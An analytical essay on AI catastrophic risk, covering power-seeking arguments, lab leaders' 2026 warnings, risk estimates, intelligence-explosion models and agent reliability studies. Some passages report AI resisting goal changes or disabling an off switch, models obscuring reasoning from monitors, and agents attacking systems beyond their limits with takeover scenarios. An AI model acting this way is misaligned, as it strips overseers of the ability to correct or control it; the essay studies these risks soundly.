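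Several researchers have tried to prove something stronger with mathematics. Thorstad's earlier paper *What power seeking theorems do not show* sets out five challenges to many of these theorems. One general difficulty with such proofs is that, while it is easy to show that most possible goals favour keeping options open, training does not pick a goal at random. Developers push hard towards some goals and away from others. They may miss, but a near miss could be much safer than a random goal or, in some cases, worse.

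In *Instrumental divergence*, Gallow (2024) accepts for the sake of argument that an agent's desires are random. He finds that a rational agent would then be more likely to make choices that leave less to chance, preserve its present desires, and give it more choices later. He does not find the same tendency towards the other items on Bostrom's list, such as acquiring resources. Disabling an off switch leaves less to chance and keeps more choices open, so his result agrees with the example. But these tendencies only shift the odds, and Gallow thinks they give at best weak support to Bostrom's conclusion that catastrophe is the default outcome.

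Whether an AI would protect its goals is also disputed. MIRI thinks a capable AI would resist having its goal changed, because the old goal would then go unachieved. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, a paper whose co-authors include Helena Ward and Jen Semler, argues that rationality does not require this. An agent that drops a goal no longer has it, so the agent is never failing to pursue a goal it has at the time. If that is right, people could correct a perfectly rational machine without resistance. The machines that companies build might still resist, because training that rewards a system for never giving up could make it protect its goals even if rationality does not require it.

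In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) concludes that there is some truth in the idea that power is a means to many different goals. But the idea may not predict much, because people often can't say which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. It predicts more about an agent with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, which would help with almost any goal. The philosophers' doubts therefore apply most to agents of middling ability, with many options and uncertain prospects, and less to the machine that MIRI describes, which could take everything at little risk to itself.

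### What people at the laboratories said in September 2026

In September 2026, senior people at AI companies publicly accepted a good part of the case MIRI had made from outside the companies. In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wrote that AI is "grown more than designed" and that nobody fully understands the result. He thinks AI could be very dangerous without surpassing people at everything, because an agent that can break into most computer systems could affect much of the world even without a body.

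Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, which is whether an AI tries to do what someone has asked, from value alignment, which is whether it holds to good principles when its instructions are unclear or its situation is strange. He worries mainly about value alignment, and he describes a weakness in each of the two main ways developers train for it.

Developers can reward a model for behaving well while it works on tasks. This works on average, but it depends on how many kinds of situation the training covers. In one of that summer's incidents, OpenAI's agents kept to a rule against manipulating people while breaking other limits. Developers can also train a model on carefully chosen material that leads it to think in a well-meaning way. If they then train it hard enough to achieve very difficult objectives, it can learn to bend that thinking to fit whatever achieves the objective. For the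 off switch, the penalty may not apply in a new situation, or the model may find a reason why it doesn't count.

Developers might still catch such failures by reading a model's reasoning. Current models often work through a problem in words before they act, and OpenAI has tried to avoid rewarding or punishing this reasoning, so that training gives models no direct incentive to hide a bad plan. Pachocki reports that this method is becoming less reliable. Models now mix their reasoning with messages to people and other AIs, and developers do have to supervise those messages. Models are also better at manipulating their own reasoning, and they can do more without writing anything down. He thinks researchers may overcome these problems, but he concludes that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

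Pachocki and MIRI disagree about what to do next. Pachocki says that GPT-6 Astra is significantly better aligned than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and he wants to build an automated researcher that would help with alignment. MIRI thinks it is unsound to rely on unaligned AI for that work. Pachocki fears machines that drive their own development, but he directs OpenAI's research towards them because he sees no other way to stay at the frontier. MIRI would instead delay superintelligence, possibly for several generations of researchers, which would require a worldwide ban.

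Two days after Pachocki's essay, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had worked on training models for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, and he wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he called their safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but not fake. Some critics took the warnings from Anthropic's staff as marketing because the company was about to sell shares to the public. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he had left two months before he would have received any shares of his own. That rules out the simplest financial motive in his case, though he could still be mistaken.

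Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, backed Coxon in the post that Marcus quotes, which gave the estimate of over 10 percent. According to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), he also wrote that the company was "not clearly on track" to solve alignment for superintelligence. Nairobi Law Monthly reports that he called the risk from current models "low" but feared what the technology might become if it soon began to improve itself. As GDN Online observed, he did not explain how AI would kill people, so his post gives Marcus nothing new to examine.

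Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI who joined its board that week, was more careful. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), he expects people to lose control permanently if they build superintelligence without more robust alignment, and thinks "most people could die" as a result. He firmly predicts the loss of control but treats mass death as only a possibility, whereas MIRI treats the two almost as one event.

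*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published on 12 September, gives two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up its own development that summer, and a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. The damage was small, but Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, an equally misaligned group of more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This would be far short of extinction. His warning can be tested, because people will know by September 2027 whether agents have become that capable.

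Amodei believes that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about how agents misbehave. MIRI's critic in the comments held a similar view, that experience with weaker systems could prepare people for stronger ones.

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects that Amodei should not be the person to set the speed. When Amodei proposed slowing the race, Anthropic was winning it and preparing to sell shares. Karpf agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse and is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine. His argument is about who should have the power to decide, so someone could accept all of it and still believe every one of MIRI's premises.

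### What the probabilities mean

The figures that circulated that month sound like rival measurements of one quantity. Mostly they are answers to different questions.

| Who | Estimate | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI's research leaders, 2025 | upward of 90% | human extinction, without an aggressive policy response in the near term |
| Hubinger, 2026 | above 10% | AI killing all humans within a decade |
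| Geoffrey Hinton, in a quotation MIRI gives | 10% | AI wiping out humanity within 20 years |
| Amodei, 2025 | 25% | things going "really, really badly" |
| Yoshua Bengio, 2023 | 20% | AI turning out "catastrophic" |

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates of the chance of "doom" from below 0.01 percent (LeCun) to 99.9 percent (the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy), and warns that the word can mean extinction, permanent disempowerment or some wider catastrophe. Even one person's estimate can change. Hinton said in April 2024 that he actually thought the risk was more than 50 percent.

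Surveys at least ask many people the same question. The largest, in 2023, received responses from 2,778 AI researchers, about 15 percent of those invited. One version of its question asked for the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), 1,321 researchers answered this version, and their median estimate, which describes a typical respondent, was 5 percent. The mean is an equally valid summary, but a minority of very high estimates raised it to 16.2 percent.

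The same survey also asked how likely an "extremely bad" outcome, such as extinction, would be if people built AI that could outperform them at every task. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) reports that 38 percent of respondents put the chance at 10 percent or more. Because the question assumes that such AI is built, someone who doubts that it is possible can still give a high number.

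These answers date from 2023, so they show what researchers believed before AI could do most of what it does now. The low response rate may also have skewed the results in either direction, since people who worry about AI or people annoyed by talk of doom may have been more willing to answer.

Who is asked can affect the answer more than how the question is worded. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports a survey that put a version of the 2023 question to people attending an event on the subject at Harvard University. Before the event, their mean estimate was 50.5 percent, about three times the researchers' figure. They had chosen to attend, they answered more than two years after the researchers, and the organisers had added the word "unimpeded" and offered ranges to choose from. Nobody can say how much of the gap each difference explains.

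Groups in a survey can differ in their response rates as well as their opinions. *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) describes a survey from 2012 and 2013 that approached about 550 people in several groups. One group had attended a conference on the philosophy of AI, where many doubted that progress would be easy, and another belonged to a Greek association of AI researchers. About 10 percent of the Greek researchers replied, compared with about 65 percent of people from conferences on human-level AI. Any average over the groups therefore gave more weight to people who already found the subject interesting.

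Experienced forecasters are another source of estimates. Future Matters reported that in 2022 a forecasting group called Samotsvety put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 38 percent if general AI arrived by 2070. Forecasters' success in predicting elections and wars is some reason to trust their reasoning. But they can learn from their mistakes on those questions, which are settled within months, while nobody would survive to learn that a forecast of extinction had been too low.

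These estimates do not establish how likely a loss of control is, but they do show that the fear is common among people who know the technology well, so it cannot be dismissed as outsiders' confusion. Few people would board an aircraft with a 5 percent chance of crashing, and a sceptic who accepts the researchers' median estimate of 5 percent has to explain why AI should need less caution. The sceptic could answer that the figure is too vague to act on, since few respondents can have worked it out from evidence, but for the same reason it should not be treated as reassuringly small.

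A single figure also doesn't show what its author expects people to do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei rejects the idea that AI carries a fixed chance of disaster. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he opposes a halt. MIRI's figure of more than 90 percent is for a future in which governments fail to act. Both could be right if companies and governments would not, by default, make the choices Amodei has in mind.

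## Whether AI could rapidly improve itself

MIRI and Amodei both worry about AI that speeds up its own development, since people would then have little time to notice a problem and correct it. Littman wrote in 2015 that such an intelligence explosion "demonstrably violates what we know of computer science and natural intelligence", and he gave four reasons. Each generation of chips costs more to manufacture, physics limits how quickly a transistor can work, many problems are too hard for any fast program, and no computer can simulate reality faster than reality itself. At the time, people could test these arguments only against theory, but AI companies now publish figures on how much of their research AI does.

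### Chips and physics

Littman traced the idea of an intelligence explosion to Moore's Law, which he described as the observation that computers have become exponentially faster since the 1950s. Rising production costs would be a serious objection if the explosion were only a continuation of that trend, because making faster chips takes factories as well as ingenuity. But Good's 1965 argument was about machines that design better machines, and a better design can be a better program for the same chips.

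Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that better algorithms have contributed most to the growth of AI's abilities in recent years. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026), he disclosed that most of the Claude models released that year took fewer than 10^26 arithmetic operations to train, the threshold at which California's law on frontier AI starts to apply. His colleague Sam McCandlish added, in remarks carried by 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), that some of those models advanced the frontier. McCandlish thinks progress may speed up as AI does more of the research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. He still regards computing power as an important foundation for that research, so the cost of chips can slow this kind of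 self-improvement without ruling it out.

The argument from physics has a similar gap. Quantum effects do limit how fast a transistor can work, as Littman said, but engineers can use more transistors at once, which is how they have gained most of their extra computing power since processor speeds levelled off in the mid-2000s. The human brain also shows that physics allows human-level intelligence in a small organ that runs on about 20 watts. There must be a limit somewhere above that, but Littman's argument works only if the limit is close to human ability, and the physics of transistors gives no reason to think it is.

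### Problems that no fast program can solve

Computer scientists call a program fast if the number of steps it needs grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem. P is the class of problems that a fast program can solve, and NP is the class for which a fast program can check a proposed answer. The hardest problems in NP are called "NP-complete", and a fast program for any one of them would give fast programs for all the rest. The P versus NP question is whether such a program exists. Most computer scientists believe that none does, and Littman's argument assumes they are right.

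His example was factoring, or splitting a large number into its prime factors, which he listed as NP-complete, but nobody has shown that it is. Most researchers doubt it, because a fast program can check a "no" answer about a number's factors as well as a "yes", and an NP-complete problem with that property would overturn another widely held belief about computation. A large enough quantum computer could also factor quickly, using a method that Peter Shor published in 1994. The mistake does not weaken the argument much, since many other problems are NP-complete, such as finding the shortest tour that visits every city on a map.

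The larger problem is that these results concern perfect answers in the worst case. If P and NP differ, every program for the tour problem will be slow or wrong on some maps, but a program may still do very well on most maps or find a tour that is nearly the shortest. Nicos Christofides showed in 1976 that, for ordinary distances, a fast program can always find a tour at most 50 percent longer than the shortest.

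Chess is even harder in theory. In 1981 Aviezri Fraenkel and David Lichtenstein proved that no fast program can play perfectly on boards of every size, and their proof holds whether or not P equals NP. Stockfish still beats every human player, because it only has to play better than they do.

Littman himself wrote that people get by because they "cheat," building a cartoonish model of the part of the world that interests them and then exploring the model. Machines can do the same, and the theory of computation does not imply that human models are the best possible. Computational hardness does protect some things. For example, if factoring is as hard as people believe, an AI running on ordinary computers cannot break a code based on it through intelligence alone, though it could still steal the password.

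Some assumed limits have also turned out to be wrong. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The standard method takes a number of steps proportional to the square of the list's length, and computer scientists had long assumed that nobody could lower the exponent of 2. They assumed the same about the exponent of 3 for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) refuted both assumptions, with exponents of 1.9992 for 3SUM and 2.9995 for shortest routes. An internal Anthropic model had produced the proof, which the two researchers simplified and strengthened.

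The practical gain is tiny. For a list of a million numbers, the new exponent saves about 1 percent of the steps, ignoring any overhead, and the list would need about 10^376 numbers for the saving to reach half. Both problems already had programs that were fast in the technical sense, so the result does not help settle P versus NP. It does show that AI can get past a limit that experts had relied on for other results.

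Littman's remaining argument was that a computer cannot accurately simulate reality faster than reality itself unfolds. This is true of a simulation that follows every particle, but astronomers predict eclipses centuries ahead, and weather services calculate tomorrow's weather well before it arrives, because they leave out nearly all the detail. The argument has more force against MIRI's picture of superhuman scientists who rely on simulation and rarely run experiments, because experiments are necessary when nobody knows which details matter.

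AI research is partly like this, since researchers often cannot tell whether a new training method works until they have trained a model with it. But they also have simplified substitutes for a full test. Kaplan explains that they can measure how well a raw model predicts text and use the result to forecast how strong it will be.

### A model of the feedback loop

None of this determines how much each improvement would help with the next one. Bostrom divided effort by difficulty, and a growth model that economists use for research makes his ratio precise. Let A be the level of AI software and R the research effort that goes into improving it. Then:

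growth rate of A = constant × R^λ × A^(−β)

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra research effort speeds up progress. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles the pace. It falls below 1 when researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) measures how quickly the work gets harder as the software improves. When people do all the research and their number stays fixed, growth slows as A rises, so a company has to keep hiring to maintain the pace.

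If AI supplies the effort, R grows with A. Putting A in the place of R gives:

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ−β)

Progress now speeds up only if λ is greater than β. Take β as 1. With λ at 1.2, each doubling of A takes 2^(−0.2) times as long as the one before, or about 0.87. With λ at 0.8, it takes 2^(0.2) times as long, or about 1.15. If the first doubling takes a year, the difference soon becomes large:

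| λ (with β = 1) | Second doubling | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 10.4 months | 3.4 months | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 13.8 months | 41.8 months | 20.2 years |

In the top row, the model implies infinitely many doublings in less than eight years. No real system can do that, so the model must fail at some point, perhaps when software reaches the physical limits Littman had in mind. In the bottom row there is no explosion, but the software still improves a thousandfold in 20 years.

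The calculation assumes that research effort doubles whenever the software does. But research also needs computer time for experiments, and better software does not create more chips. Suppose effort depends equally on AI labour and computing power, so R is the square root of their product. If computing power stays fixed, R grows only as the square root of A, and progress speeds up only if λ is more than twice β. A loop that would keep speeding up with unlimited chips could therefore slow down with a fixed supply. However, researchers might reduce the need for chips by learning to get more from each experiment.

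### The slowest steps

A project moves no faster than its slowest necessary parts. Suppose one takes 100 days and AI makes 80 days' worth of the work instantaneous. The other 20 days remain, so the whole project runs five times as fast, and no further improvement in those 80 days' worth of tasks can help. The general formula is:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of work left unchanged + share accelerated ÷ factor of acceleration)

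If AI does the 80 percent ten times faster instead of instantly, the speed-up is only about 3.6 times. To make the project ten times as fast, AI would have to do 90 percent of the work instantly, and to make it a hundred times as fast, it would have to do 99 percent instantly. Automating the last few tasks therefore speeds up the project far more than automating the first ones, and a company could automate most of its research without seeing anything like an explosion. But the same arithmetic means the pace could jump late in the process, when AI takes over the final human tasks and only computing power limits it.

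In *Research acceleration* (6 September 2026), OpenAI expected this kind of shift. It wrote that the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and become the important bottlenecks, and that computing power may matter more as other obstacles shrink. Its agents had already reduced researchers' need for help with broken experiments. Several teams that held office hours for this saw attendance fall, and one team stopped holding them.

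Bottlenecks also explain why the amount of code written is a poor guide to progress. In June 2026, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, wrote a post on what this implies for research, and the discussion of his post includes a simple calculation. Suppose engineers used to spend half their time coding and half on other work, and each piece of code requires a fixed amount of that other work. If coding became instantaneous, they could spend all their time on the other work, which would let them use at most twice as much code.

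An eightfold increase therefore means that some of the extra code does not need that other work, or that much of it is worth less. One person in the discussion suggested that engineers now test more product ideas but find good ones about as often as before. Kwa noted that others at METR disagree with his assumptions. Anthropic wrote that it had not reached full recursive self-improvement, which it said was "not inevitable" but could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for.

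### What OpenAI's agents can do

By September, OpenAI believed it had built an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. But in the six months before the September report, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

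OpenAI brought its figures up to date on 18 November in a second report, also called *Research acceleration* (2026) but subtitled *The jagged frontier*. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) gives the share of delegated tasks that agents completed without help:

| Time a person would need | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Two to four hours | 23% | 46% |
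| Four to eight hours | 13% | 35% |

Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents succeeded in 79 percent of tasks monitoring training runs but failed in 75 percent of complex tasks on inference code, the software that runs a finished model for its users. The 79 percent figure therefore overstates how much a laboratory that needs both kinds of work would gain from agents.

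The models improved, but researchers also changed the tasks they gave them, and both could have contributed to the rise since March. Researchers may have learned which tasks agents do well, which would exaggerate the models' improvement. The September report also noted a shift towards longer and more ambitious tasks, which would lower success rates and hide some of the improvement.

Researchers' use of agents is easier to measure than what they gain from it. The median researcher used a little over $600 of AI a day at list prices in mid-August and $2,400 in October. Agents now work the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days per researcher each day. In a survey of 101 people, the median respondent said they would give up 40 percent of the team's staff for three months of access to the best agents. The respondents know the agents well and value them highly, but the choice was hypothetical.

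Those researchers still complained about the agents' judgement. High-level planning made up a very small share of what agents wrote up to August. Staff credited people with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but said Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, had helped produce key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra, which came out in November. One researcher had "no confidence" of staying better than AI at coming up with ideas. If that researcher is right, one of the slowest steps may soon become much faster.

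### A trial of open-ended research

The tasks in OpenAI's figures mostly have outcomes that somebody can check. Research also involves choosing what to test and recognising that an approach has failed. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that AI can do this yet, and they cite a July 2026 trial as their reason. In that trial, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) used a method they call shadow evaluation. They gave an agent the central question of a good research paper that was not yet public, then asked researchers who had written the paper to grade the agent's version as they would a conference submission. The agent could not find the answer online, and the graders had spent months on the same question.

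Kirgis and colleagues used two papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far developers can control them. The other was about models that make predictions from tables of data and how to detect when new data no longer resembles the old. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for using the model, and separate funds for experiments on rented chips. It could browse the web, delegate work to other agents, and ask AI reviewers for criticism.

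The graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They found the choice of data and experiments hard to justify, the conclusions unsupported, and the writing very difficult to follow. One agent had tried a few signals inside a model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal existed.

The agents did much better at the engineering. They reviewed the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and repaired crashed machines with almost no help. Before the trial, 9 of the 11 collaborators who answered the question had expected them to get stuck on errors they could not resolve. The graders also found a few of the minor results interesting and noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own.

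The agents were bad at deciding what to do with disappointing results. They tested their most ambitious ideas on small or artificial datasets, gave them up within ten hours, and settled for weaker claims. The agent working on personas had planned about 42 hours of exploration but stopped after five. Both agents finished with more than half their credit unspent. Their reviewing tool rejected every draft, over about fifteen rounds, and identified many of the same faults that the human graders did. The agents added caveats instead of changing the research.

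This last result could be encouraging or worrying. If AI can recognise bad research more reliably than it can produce good research, developers might use its judgements as a training reward, and agents might improve quickly. But the reviewing tool was never given a good paper, so the trial cannot show whether it can tell good work from bad or would reject any paper.

Two papers are a very small sample. The graders also knew they were reading an AI's work and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues point out that ordinary peer review has problems too, since experiments at NeurIPS found that a second committee would reject about half of the accepted papers. To check whether the choice of model or software explained the failure, the team repeated one task with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software, and nearly all the same faults appeared.

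The trial also came before the stronger models of the autumn, though those models' successes in mathematics are little evidence of how well they would do research that a computer cannot check. Kapoor and colleagues wrote in November of a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks that are easy to verify and on open-ended ones, and they plan to repeat the trial with better models. Nobody knows how large this gap must be to prevent an intelligence explosion. Developers can make considerable progress just by improving a measurable score, such as the cost of training a model to a given standard, and Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know how much of AI development consists of such work.

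Even in mathematics, checking takes time. The Rundown AI reports that OpenAI released mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October, then withdrew three manuscripts the next day because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. If agents propose many more improvements to AI, laboratories will have to find out which ones work.

### Whether progress is speeding up

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published in November, drew on internal evidence that other outsiders cannot see. According to The Rundown AI's summary, Anthropic's models were improving on clearly defined tasks at 1.9 times their historical rate, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged that AI assistance probably explained most of the acceleration. In the bottleneck formula, a laboratory would get a 1.9-fold speed-up by making just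 under half of its work instantaneous.

Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. That claim is broader than what METR measured, because gains on clearly defined tasks may not carry over to other work. METR had no comparison group, and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also said that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

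Anthropic's index, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, supports the same conclusion. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. Leading a task means doing most of it from a broad instruction while people supervise. The ratings came partly from Claude, so this figure deserves less weight than METR's.

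The most dramatic curve comes from 13 OpenAI models, measured before the training that turns a raw text predictor into a useful assistant. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reports that log-perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better, fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

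This does not mean that AI as a whole began to improve seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that raw models barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while later training made OpenAI's products far more capable. The curve therefore leaves out most of the progress of those years, which makes its recent part look steeper by comparison. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this, though OpenAI admits that it tested the models on a small amount of text. Even so, the curve is evidence against the view that the basic training of language models had run out of improvements. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) at METR also found, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, that public models were rapidly getting better at skills useful for AI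 research, and that these skills were becoming harder to measure.

Acceleration alone does not show that λ is greater than β. When AI first takes over research tasks, research effort jumps, and progress speeds up for a while even if each further gain is harder to find. Companies also bought more chips during the same period, which speeds up research on its own. To show that AI's improvements to itself sustain the acceleration, researchers would have to see the pace keep rising while staff and computing power stayed the same.

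The futurist Ramez Naam argues in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (2026) that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He does not use the model above, but if his "strength" means λ divided by β, he puts that ratio between 0.1 and 0.2. With β at 1, each doubling would then take 1.7 to 1.9 times as long as the last, so without other help the loop would slow down very quickly. Naam still expects AI to improve extremely fast compared with other technologies, because companies keep adding resources.

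Naam published the estimate in September and supported it partly by arguing that nobody could see signs of acceleration. The November evidence from METR and OpenAI considerably weakens that argument. It weakens his estimate less, because even a weak loop can produce a burst of progress when a company's use of agents grows elevenfold. Naam says that the data are poor and that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI. He is a declared sceptic, and his figure is a reasoned estimate that a modest change in λ or β could overturn.

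The economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay on his blog, is undecided about an intelligence explosion and doubts that the question matters much in practice. He expects the AI of 2040 to look "godlike" whether or not an explosion happens in 2027. But whether one happens matters a good deal for control. A laboratory whose models improve a thousandfold over 20 years can study each generation before it builds the next. In the fast case of the growth model, it would have less than four months to do so during the tenth doubling.

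## Whether AI is reliable enough to act alone

AI that speeds up its own development could become far more capable and still make too many mistakes to carry out a long plan. A takeover would require a very long plan, and one mistake could reveal it. The philosopher Gus Skorburg (2026) argues in *Will AI Harm Us?* that this unreliability protects people from a sudden takeover "for now anyway". Capability is whether a system can succeed at a task at all, while reliability is how consistently and predictably it succeeds. Skorburg thinks the reliability of AI agents lags far behind their capability.

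Skorburg contrasts these agents with Waymo's cars, which started on the new, gridded streets of sunny suburban Phoenix and took on harder driving only after they were reliable there. Developers of language models instead first released agents that could attempt almost anything, and the agents' reliability has been catching up since.

### Counting successes

Whether a success rate is good enough depends on the job. Take a model that succeeds 80 percent of the time, and suppose that its tries are independent, so one failure does not make another more likely. If it gets four tries, then:

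chance of at least one success = 1 − 0.2^4 = 99.8%

chance of four successes in a row = 0.8^4 = 41%

Researchers call these measures pass@4 and pass^4. A mathematician looking for a proof cares about pass@4, because one correct proof is enough and a computer can reject the incorrect ones. A bank that lets an agent handle payments cares about pass^4, because the agent needs to get every payment right.

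Long tasks are harder still, because an error at any step can spoil the result. If the errors are independent and nobody corrects them, the chance of finishing is the success rate per step multiplied by itself once for every step:

| Success rate per step | 10 steps | 100 steps | 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

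An agent that makes a tenth as many errors can therefore take about ten times as many steps with the same chance of finishing.

### Tests of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes its approach from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers do not judge a system by its average performance. It divides reliability into four dimensions. Consistency is whether an agent gets the same result when it repeats a task, and robustness is whether it copes with changed conditions. Predictability is whether its stated confidence matches its results, and safety is how much harm its failures cause.

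The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. One set of 165 tasks involved browsing the web and handling files, and another set of 26 simulated an airline's customer service. Each agent attempted every task five times. They also reworded the instructions, changed the format of data, and gave the agents' tools a 20 percent chance of failing.

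Over those two years, overall reliability improved moderately in customer service and barely at all on the web and file tasks. Agents coped well with broken tools, but a harmless rewording of the instructions could still change the outcome. Newer models were better at estimating how often they would succeed, but on the web and file tasks they were no better at telling which of their answers were right, and some of the most recent were worse. Newer models also broke fewer safety rules than older ones. Their most common violation was charging or refunding the wrong amount.

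Rabanser and colleagues score the consistency of results on a task as (2p − 1)^2, where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. If a new model succeeds half the time at a task its predecessor could never do, the score on that task falls from 1 to 0. This keeps consistency separate from ability, but a flat score can hide real progress on hard tasks. The tests also used only two sets of tasks and came before the strongest models of the autumn.

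Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity's First Exam*, tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many of the mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models answered 96 to 98 percent correctly on a single try. They were right at least once in every family, but averaged only 85.8 percent when they had to be right every time. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra led with 92.4 percent.

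Most of that drop comes from errors compounding across answers. Four independent answers, each with a 96 to 98 percent chance of being right, would all be right 85 to 92 percent of the time. Kelly and colleagues also included an original question only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and reviewers found the failure absurd. The exam therefore shows that strange failures persist, but it doesn't measure how often they occur in ordinary use. Visual perception accounted for 73 percent of the wrong answers, so the failures matter more for a robot than for an agent that works mainly with text and code.

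Professional work is a more demanding test. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), from the research group Epoch AI, tested six models on real tasks from the group's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, not even Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which lead its index of AI capabilities. One employer's tasks cannot represent all work, but outdated models are unlikely to explain the result.

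### How companies use agents

Companies that depend on agents have mostly responded by giving them short tasks. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, 86 of whom had systems in use or in pilot trials. Sixty-eight percent of these agents took at most ten steps before a person stepped in, and 74 percent of the teams relied mainly on people to evaluate the results. Reliability was the developers' biggest challenge.

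An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish ten steps without an error about nine times out of ten, so a ten-step limit makes sense. Several teams also found that switching to a more capable model could break a system built around an older one, so some kept the older model. Pan and colleagues conclude that developers knowingly give up some capability in return for control.

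Their figures date from April to November 2025 and come largely from the researchers' professional networks, so they are not good estimates of how companies use agents now. They also reflect what employers allowed, which may be much less than the agents could do. For example, Kirgis and colleagues let their research agents work for days with almost no help.

### How long a task agents can complete

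METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It pays skilled professionals to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and uses their times to measure each task's length. An agent then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to show how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 percent success rate, and the 80 percent horizon is defined the same way.

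METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, not how long an agent can work alone. Agents usually complete a task several times faster than a person would. The comparison is also with a person new to the project, who needs longer than an experienced colleague.

A model's 50 percent and 80 percent horizons can be far apart. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) lists METR's August 2025 figures for GPT-5 as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 percent and 25 minutes at 80 percent. By February 2026, METR put the 50 percent horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, up from about five hours for a model released two and a half months earlier. Cotra (2026) had predicted in January that this horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, she thought that was much too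 low.

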